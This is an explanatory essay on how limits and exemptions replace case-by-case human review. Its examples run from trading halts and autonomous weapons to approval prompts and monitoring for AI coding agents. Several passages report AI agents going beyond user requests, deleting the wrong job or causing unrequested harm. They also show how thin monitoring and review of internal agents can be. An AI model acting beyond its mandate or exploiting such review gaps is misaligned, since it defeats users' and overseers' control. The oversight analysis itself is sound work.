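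The failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen without automatic safeguards. According to the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, which the day's orders accidentally switched on. The function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the server made over four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and was soon sold to a competitor.

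Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. It ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these built up evenly, they grew by about $148 million a minute, and a working limit would have stopped the server in less than a second. A review that examined only the limits on paper would have passed them. A test order large enough to break the limit would have shown that it was not connected.

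### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt might cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect trading to stop once the market has fallen 7%, those who need to sell may hurry to do so at 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders may bring their orders forward in this way. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with a more detailed model, in which prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it than they would be without a halt.

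From 4 January 2016, China's exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. It did so again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. When trading resumed after the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had reason to sell at once. But worries about the currency and about sales by large shareholders were also pushing prices down, so these four days can't show how far the market would have fallen without the rule.

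Longer studies disagree about the effect. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) analysed five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move only a fixed percentage each day. They found clear evidence that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weak evidence for the lower one. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction. Investors have much less reason to panic about waiting a few minutes than about being unable to sell until the next day.

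*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared paused and unpaused shares on the Nasdaq exchange. It found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. This counts against the idea that a pause calms people down, though a better price may be worth some volatility.

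Falls of 7% in the stock index triggered the American market-wide trading halt four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run or use the system, so they weren't neutral, and they couldn't observe the same days without a halt. The index never reached the 13% threshold. It fell further after the halt on the 16th, ending the day down 12%, but recovered after the halt on the 18th to end down about 5%.

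These halts are also a weak test of the magnet effect. Three of them came within about five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight had pushed index futures down to their 5% limit, so traders had hardly any time to see the index nearing the threshold. Later falls are inconclusive too. On 5 August 2024 South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index had fallen 8%, and the index closed only slightly lower, down 8.8%. On 4 April 2025 the S&P 500 fell 6% without reaching the 7% threshold. The evidence suggests that a short halt, with a wide gap before the next threshold, carries much less risk than China's design did.

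These market halts are cooling-off periods, like Singapore's 24-hour wait for large bank transfers. The people who use the time are mostly those who placed the orders, and none of the halts brings in a reviewer for individual orders.

### Reviewing the weapon instead of the shot

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive permits such weapons but requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

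Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But a weapon that needs a person's approval for every target is not autonomous under the directive's own definition, and a person's only role with an autonomous weapon may be to switch it on.

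The directive does require senior officials to review each new type of autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve it. Before operational use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary in charge of acquisition replaces the one in charge of research.

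At the first review, these officials check that the design keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or get input from the operator. At the second, they need evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to fool the system. They also check that operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon off. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. By default, it stays out of service unless the officials approve it.

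This review can take months because it does not take place during an attack. It also depends heavily on testing, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

The January 2023 text still seems to be in force in early December 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review into law, add a register of failures and near misses, and ban using these technologies for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

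### The exemption for defensive weapons

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The best-known class protects bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the system and be able to stop it, and the system may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles.

A person can't approve each shot when several missiles attack a ship at once. If the ship's radar first detects a missile 27 kilometres away and the missile flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has 30 seconds. With ten missiles, that leaves three seconds for each. If the ship waited for approval, most of them would get through.

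A minute of human judgement may not help much either. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as an anti-radar missile. According to a British military inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. The case also shows that a rule allowing a weapon to target only equipment doesn't protect people inside that equipment.

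However, having only seconds to respond to an attack does not justify skipping a review that happens years earlier. The better argument for the exemption is that navies and armies have used such defences for decades and know them well. The systems protect a limited area, their operators can shut them down, and they still go through ordinary testing, legal review and purchasing approval. A second layer of approval might delay a useful defence without finding many problems. This argument is strong for an improved version of a familiar ship's gun, but weaker for new AI software, which can qualify for the same exemption without such a record.

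The exempt class has already widened once. The original 2012 directive covered the defence of installations and platforms with people in or on them. The 2023 revision added networked defences, where the weapon may be away from the site it protects, and the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment. For these uncrewed vehicles and vessels, the text doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. An exemption that began with protecting people under attack now also covers an uncrewed boat, even though losing the boat might well be better than shooting down the wrong aircraft.

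Breaking Defense described the revision at the time as a clarification that imposed no major new limits. The revision's flowchart and advisory group make the procedure easier to follow. The directive requires the Pentagon to document why each weapon qualifies for an exemption, and forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in other ways without approval. But it doesn't require anyone to publish how many weapons are exempt, so outsiders can't calculate what share of weapons the review covers.

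The class can also grow without another change to the text. Cheap drones have made defences against them necessary in many more places, and the Pentagon wants those defences quickly. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A November version requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a special task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

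These memos concern counter-drone approvals in general and do not change Directive 3000.09. Recording the harm caused by delay is reasonable, since people can die when a defence comes late. But if officials have to report every refusal and nobody counts the accidents that refusals prevented, approving becomes the safer choice for their careers.

Software that recommends targets can also go unreviewed, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is therefore exempt, if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. If software proposes a hundred targets and an operator accepts each with a click, the operator has formally selected them all. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. Employers create a similar problem when they call their scoring software "decision support".

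The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military needs if any of the senior reviewers asks. The waiver paragraph sets no expiry date and does not require a later review, but the directive's separate rules on testing and human judgement still apply. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, records that Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers. That should make repeated urgent waivers harder to overlook.

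### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (super intelligence), the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

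Those two statements differ greatly in scope. Requiring a human role in *any* military decision could rule out a ship's automatic gun, while requiring one only in *major* actions would not. Even the broader version might allow the gun if switching it on counts as human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

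China's official account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent described the military agreement in a CNBC television interview. By contrast, Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that after President Biden met Xi in 2024, the White House put in writing that both leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

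Definitions would matter in any written version of the new agreement. China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running, according to Breaking Defense. Almost no military would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would change little. The agreement is probably best read as a political signal, and it doesn't yet limit any particular system.

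A channel for handling AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to set up in September (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026), may be more useful in practice. If an automated defence fired at the wrong aircraft, officials could at least explain the mistake before the other side responded.

### What people give up by reviewing limits

In both trading and missile defence, people approve limits in advance, machines enforce them in each case, and people investigate after something has stopped or gone wrong. Companies can do the same with AI agents by setting a spending cap before an agent starts work.

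The method is good at containing a fault that keeps repeating. The damage is roughly

total damage = damage per minute × minutes until the system stops

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Stopping the server after one minute would have saved around $450 million, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

It is much worse at protecting any one person from a mistake. Suppose a lender pauses its software whenever it refuses more than 300 applicants a day. If the software normally refuses 200, ten of them wrongly, it won't be paused. A reviewer who read each refusal might notice that one applicant's income was missing a zero, but the limit depends only on the number of refusals. Ms T's £1,075 rent deposit would also have passed almost any limit on the size of payments.

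Limits also work only if someone has foreseen the danger. The American market-wide halt did not trigger in the flash crash because the market fell slightly less than the required 10%, even though some individual shares were trading at a penny.

Reviewing a case afterwards can't always undo the harm, either. Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades, but nothing could be done for the Tornado's crew. Stopping the system can also be dangerous. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell their shares, but a ship whose defences shut down during an attack may sink. An organisation that replaces case-by-case review with limits therefore needs to know what happens to the people who depend on the system while it is stopped. A lender can pause its software more easily, because its staff can decide the waiting applications by hand.

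## Do people keep reviewing what AI agents ask to do?

A share trade is over before anyone could review it, but an AI agent can stop and wait for an answer. An AI agent is software built on a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. It can run a command to delete old files, not just suggest one as a chatbot can.

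An approval step pauses that loop. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command, sending a message or buying something, and waits for its user to approve it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) also counts pauses for clarification as human checkpoints. If the user never answers, the action doesn't happen, which protects the user but leaves the agent idle.

The pause for human review before an agent acts is usually a product setting or a company policy. Laws on automated decisions mostly protect people from decisions about them, so they might apply if an agent dismissed an employee, but not when it edits its user's own files. The reviewer can therefore often switch the pause off.

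### What the usage figures count

The most detailed data come from Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code. When the company introduced an automatic alternative in March 2026, the default setting asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people used these requests:

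| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 97% | Permission requests that users approve |
| 39% | Plans that users reject when the agent presents one for approval |
| 62% | Users who have ever switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that start with the requests switched off |

The 97% covers only the requests that users see. It excludes sessions started with requests switched off and commands that users have exempted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that exempts some commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad. These could be shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of users had approved nearly everything in advance.

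An earlier Anthropic study, published in February, examined how users' habits change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by around 750 sessions. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

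### Fatigue, trust or a different way of supervising?

Like a low overturn rate, a high approval rate doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests.

Anthropic tested whether people keep reviewing an AI agent's permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on a coding project in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

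That decline looks like fatigue. The testers weren't risking their own files, though, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. Even so, manual approval would stop most dangerous commands only if people were several times more careful with their own projects than the testers were.

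The February study attributes the rise in automatic approval to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder writes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt at nearly twice the rate of new users, but still in only about 9% of turns. An interruption also comes too late to save a file that the agent deletes in a second, and the study's rates don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

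Some of the rise in automatic approval may have nothing to do with vigilance. Approval requests were on by default, so people who never wanted them would have turned them off as soon as they found the setting.

People reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped reading. Many of the rejections of plans may be about taste rather than danger, but a plan is one question about the whole task, and a user can answer it without having already clicked "approve" 50 times. Reviewing a plan is also useful because it happens before the work starts, and errors often begin early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible much later.

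### Checking the work without finding the error

People can also review an agent's finished work carefully and still miss the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and in the other two passed the check but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

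Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness doesn't explain this, because participants did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. But many repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with an ordinary charge would pass, but adding an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

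Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. An employer that wants meaningful review should therefore choose reviewers who could do the task themselves, which is difficult if it bought the agent because it had too few such people.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so a compulsory ten-minute wait wouldn't necessarily produce the same result. Seeing their results halfway through may have helped more. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice could also explain some of the increase.

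A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average would change with a different set of tasks.

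### How much of an agent's work needs review?

If an agent could tell when it was likely to be wrong, its user could review only those cases. In *READY or Not*, a study from the company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much work this would save. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about medical records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in every answer. A clinician would review only the answers with confidence below a chosen level.

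GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5% on the half of the cases that the researchers used to set these levels. For the other half, they required each system and its clinicians together to be at least 76% reliable. Under that requirement, clinicians needed to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.

The systems differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The combined reliability is

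reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The reported results imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An organisation that chose between them by overall accuracy would miss this difference and might hire too few reviewers.

No clinician reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is optimistic given how often wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but the one with GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

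The size of the gap also depends on the target. Both arrangements overshot it, reaching 85.6% and 82.8%, because a system that gives only certain confidence values can send only certain shares of cases for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence values and could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed everything.

### When agents work faster than their reviewers

Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A customer quoted in Anthropic's promotional article *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work in the morning. If the agent had needed permission soon after it started, the work would have stopped until morning.

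Many organisations still keep people closely involved. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

AI developers themselves leave far more of their agents' work unreviewed. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. Other AI models monitor these agents and flag roughly 100,000 records of their work each week, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic and OpenAI review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do.

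Software filters and summarises the flags before people review those 50, so they aren't a random sample, and many of the rest may be false alarms. But the review happens after the fact, so an agent can continue while its flag waits. If a serious incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a person, reviewers working at the usual rate would take 100 weeks to get through them. The company could presumably move staff from other jobs, though nobody outside the company knows how quickly.

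Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report how long this process takes, either to the US government or in their published safety reports. Their measure, time-to-review-and-patch, is the sum of three delays:

time-to-review-and-patch = action to flag + flag to review + review to fix

In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. Hiring more reviewers could have saved at most three minutes, while giving the first reviewer the authority and means to stop the run might have saved most of the 2.5 hours. It therefore helps to report the three delays separately.

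Like averages for gun checks, the measure leaves out cases that nobody reviews. A company could therefore report excellent review times for 50 flags and omit the other 99,950. To reveal this, it would also have to publish the share of flags that people never open. Pistillo and colleagues want separate figures for flags that AI agents resolve alone, and a test of how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the staff.

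### What can replace step-by-step approval?

For purchases, the simplest replacement for reviewing every request is a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend £50 at a time and £200 a week without asking. Its user approves only the larger purchases and can't lose more than £200 a week on the others. Without the weekly limit, a faulty agent could place the same £40 order a hundred times. A spending limit won't stop an agent from sending an embarrassing email, though, because sending it costs nothing.

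Another option is to ask only about actions that the user can't undo. In its automatic mode, Claude Code edits files in the user's project without a check, since programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. They may not be able to restore shared data that an agent deletes. However, it is hard to know which actions can be undone. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases.

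Some actions can be delayed so that they can be reviewed together. Wang and colleagues describe a system that collects an agent's outgoing actions and checks them as a group before releasing them. A user could review 30 draft emails the same way, in one sitting, which would also make it easier to notice if two of them contradict each other.

Software developers have mostly chosen a fourth replacement, a second AI model that screens requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who says "cancel my job". The agent tries to delete the job with the closest name, which might belong to a colleague. The screening model should block this because the user never identified that job. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

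In Anthropic's first tests, the screening model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

Using both the testers and the model would have stopped few more commands than using the model alone, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 that the model missed. Wang and colleagues point out that a second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. People might do better if they saw five doubtful requests a day instead of hundreds of routine ones, but this experiment didn't test that.

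Evidence from real use also supports this, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. However, users chose their own setting and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also screens actions with a second model by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this model blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

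The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy is not an inevitable result of greater capability. Anthropic made such a choice on 14 August 2026, when it switched the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans to automatic screening. Users can switch back, and the company still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

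## Which rules keep exceptions from replacing review?

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default on its own because no law required the pause. A hold that protects customers, benefit claimants or workers needs stronger backing, since the organisation that must wait for the review often also decides who can skip it. Lawmakers and auditors have tried several ways to limit exceptions. Few of these attempts involve AI, but most have published results.

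### Freeze first, then review

Software can take a small, reversible step, such as freezing an account, and a person can decide within hours whether to keep the freeze. The freeze stops a fraud immediately, and if the review is fast, an honest customer loses access to the account for only an afternoon. Without a fast review, this approach doesn't work.

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, stopped thousands of child benefit payments in 2025, with no fast review afterwards. It had matched claims against airline passenger data to find parents who had moved abroad. HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend a payment, so these weren't strictly automated decisions, but they show how a slow review keeps payments frozen for longer.

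The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a promising pilot in 2024. Experienced staff first looked for payroll records showing that the parent still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible. Those staff weren't available when the full programme began in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

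By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Many received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions and had a month to reply. About 59% turned out to be eligible or left the programme once HMRC had checked their payroll records. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restart a payment.

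A month's notice would have cost roughly £1.5 million, which is small compared with the £60 million HMRC expects to save from these enquiries. The £1.5 million is the cost of paying the ineligible 38% for one more month, at an average of about £160 per family. With notice, up to 14,000 eligible claimants could have avoided a sudden loss of income. HMRC has given a month's notice since restarting the programme in March 2026.

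A freeze suits an online account better, because a reviewer can often decide the case from the company's own records. The freeze should also expire. HMRC's suspensions continued until claimants proved they were eligible, so claimants went without payments during every delay.

### Holding only the decisions that do serious harm

Seattle has a law of this kind for gig workers. Since January 2025, companies have had to give notice and follow set steps before most deactivations, including temporary ones, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. A company must first investigate fairly. It can deactivate someone immediately only for "egregious misconduct" or where another law requires it. Uber and Instacart tried to block the law, but in March 2026 an appeals court panel upheld a lower court's refusal to block it.

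KUOW's *Seattle becomes first in U.S. to protect gig workers from sudden 'deactivation'* reports that the council added the exception for egregious behaviour after the app companies objected to the first draft. The exception is reasonable, but the company decides which accusations count as egregious. Until June 2027, the city can investigate whether a company followed the procedure, but not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation. A worker who disputes the reason before then has to challenge the company and, if that fails, sue.

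### Exemptions that organisations have to earn

Under European payment law, banks lose an exemption from a security check if their fraud rate stays too high. Banks normally have to verify an electronic payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. They can skip this for remote payments that their software rates as low-risk, but only while their fraud rate stays at or below a ceiling. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a bank must report a breach immediately and stop using the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the ceiling. To use it again, the bank must show the regulator that its fraud rate has come back down. Although this exemption covers a security check, the same mechanism could work for exemptions from human review.

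The fraud rate covers exempt and verified payments together, so a bank can't improve it by relabelling payments. But the combined rate can stay low even when exempt payments have a high fraud rate. Suppose a fifth of a bank's remote payments by value are exempt and lose 0.3% to fraud, while the rest lose 0.05%. The combined rate is 0.1%, so under a ceiling of 0.13% the bank could keep the exemption even though exempt payments have six times the fraud rate of the rest.

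The results so far are fairly good. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority jointly publish fraud rates for each exemption. Between early 2022 and late 2024, fraud on remote card payments under the low-risk exemption fell from 0.10% to 0.08% of their value, even though banks used the exemption for a growing share of unverified payments. The ceiling may not have caused the fall. The rate is still more than twice the average for all card payments, although that average includes payments in shops, which are generally safer.

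An exemption that is too hard to earn creates pressure for a looser one. Texas exempts doctors from prior authorisation for a particular service, under what is known as a gold card, if the insurer has approved at least 90% of their requests for it. Only 3% of clinicians qualified under the original 2021 law, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. Illinois has a similar law, and its hospital association has already said it would go back to the legislature if so few qualified there.

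Texas insurers can also withdraw a gold card only in January. The Texas Association of Health Plans' *TDI Goldcarding FAQ* (2025) says that an exemption based on requests up to June 2025 cannot be withdrawn before January 2027. The insurer must first review a random sample of 5 to 20 claims and find that fewer than 90% meet its criteria, according to the Texas Insurance Code's *Denial or Rescission of Preauthorization Exemption* (2026).

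Samples that small often give the wrong result. With five claims, a single bad one puts a doctor below 90%, so a doctor whose claims are sound 95% of the time would fail 23% of such tests, while one whose claims are sound 80% of the time would pass 33% of them. With 20 claims, the first doctor would fail about 8% of the time and the second would pass 21% of the time.

The European design is probably better for exemptions from human review, because a European bank has to provide evidence to get an exemption back, while in Texas an insurer has to gather evidence to end one.

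### A legal minimum for coverage

Lawmakers can also cap the share of decisions that are exempt from review, however good the reasons for each exemption. For disability benefits, where state officials decide the claims, American law requires the federal government to review at least half of the officials' approvals before they take effect.

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* shows that the agency reviewed 51.3% of approvals in the 2024 financial year, or 354,496 cases. It returned 4.1% to the states for correction and expected 1.6% to become refusals. The programme, including a small number of other reviews, cost $74 million and should save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes.

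This is the break-even formula (p × r × L > c) with a very large L. Each review costs about $207, including the cost of appeals. Only about one in 113 reviews leads to a refusal or termination that survives appeal, but each of those saves around $290,000, so it's worth checking 112 sound decisions to find one mistake.

The calculation leaves out the review's burden on applicants, who may wait longer for their money. The agency also expects appeals to overturn about 2,500 of the 5,700 reversals, so many people will lose a benefit and then have to win it back. The minimum applies only to approvals, so it protects public funds but doesn't help people whom a state has wrongly refused.

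An organisation can also meet a minimum by reviewing the wrong cases. A company that wanted to save money could fill its quota with the cases its staff could approve fastest. The Social Security Administration seems to avoid this problem. It reviewed 72% of disability insurance approvals for people who also received a means-tested benefit, where errors were slightly more common, and 44% of the others.

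A cap on how many decisions can be exempt can also force people to check harmless ones. In Europe, about 60% of electronic card payments skip two-factor authentication, mainly because they are contactless, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Payments directive 'has helped lower fraud'*. A 50% cap would make shoppers enter their PINs more often for purchases like coffee, where there is little fraud. A better rule would cap the share of all errors that come from exempt decisions, but someone would have to measure those errors.

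### Publishing the figures and sampling exempt cases

Publishing only overall coverage isn't enough, because it would have hidden two patterns in the European fraud data. In 2024, banks classed 26% of unverified remote card payments as outside the rule. The ECB says this share is high enough to warrant investigation, because regulators had already clarified that most card payments fall within the rule. In late 2024, these payments also had the highest fraud rate of any unverified group, at 0.16% of their value.

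Gig companies in Seattle must report to the city's labour office every quarter on deactivations, workers' challenges to them, and reinstatements. These reports will help outsiders only if the city publishes them.

Monitoring how often reviewers overrule software can distort their decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors. If a law made companies publish how often reviewers disagree with the software, some managers would probably set a target for that rate.

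Planted errors are harder to manipulate. In airport security, software already adds fictional weapons to some X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener immediately whether they spotted one. Companies could publish the share of planted errors that their reviewers find.

A random sample of exempt decisions can include a larger share of some types than others. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. The organisation then has to weight the results to estimate the total number of errors. If it reviews 10% of large payments and 1% of small ones, each error it finds represents about 10 errors among the large payments or about 100 among the small ones.

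Twenty claims are weak evidence about one Texas doctor, but pooling 20 claims from each of 500 doctors would give a good estimate of how often exempt doctors as a group request unnecessary care. Ravi Gupta, a professor of medicine at Johns Hopkins University, worries that doctors may become less careful once they are exempt, and a pooled sample could test this.

### Enough reviewers, and a penalty for pretending

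HMRC dropped its payroll check because it was short of experienced staff. A law could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of reviewers for every thousand held decisions. None of the general laws on automated decisions described earlier sets such a minimum, and the idea seems untested. It might still fail, since HMRC's temporary workers would have counted towards the minimum.

The reverse rule, which limits the software to as many cases as reviewers can handle, is easier to enforce. When HMRC restarted its programme, it opened at most 50 new cases a week and later 100, down from a peak of 5,240. At 100 a week, the original 23,794 cases would have taken over four and a half years, so a permanent cap at that level would have given up most of the savings. HMRC has since told Parliament that it ended the low-volume phase once it was assured that its improvements were working.

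Penalties for nominal review have to be larger than they look. Suppose a company cuts its reviews from ten minutes to one. With 10,000 reviews a month and staff costs of £20 an hour, it saves £360,000 a year. A fine discourages this only if

fine > saving ÷ chance of getting caught

If a company had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught each year, the fine would have to exceed £3.6 million. The Dutch fine on Uber was far larger, but the authority had found no human involvement in the suspensions, which is easier to prove than a careless review. Planted errors would also help, because they raise the chance of catching a company whose reviewers approve decisions without checking them.

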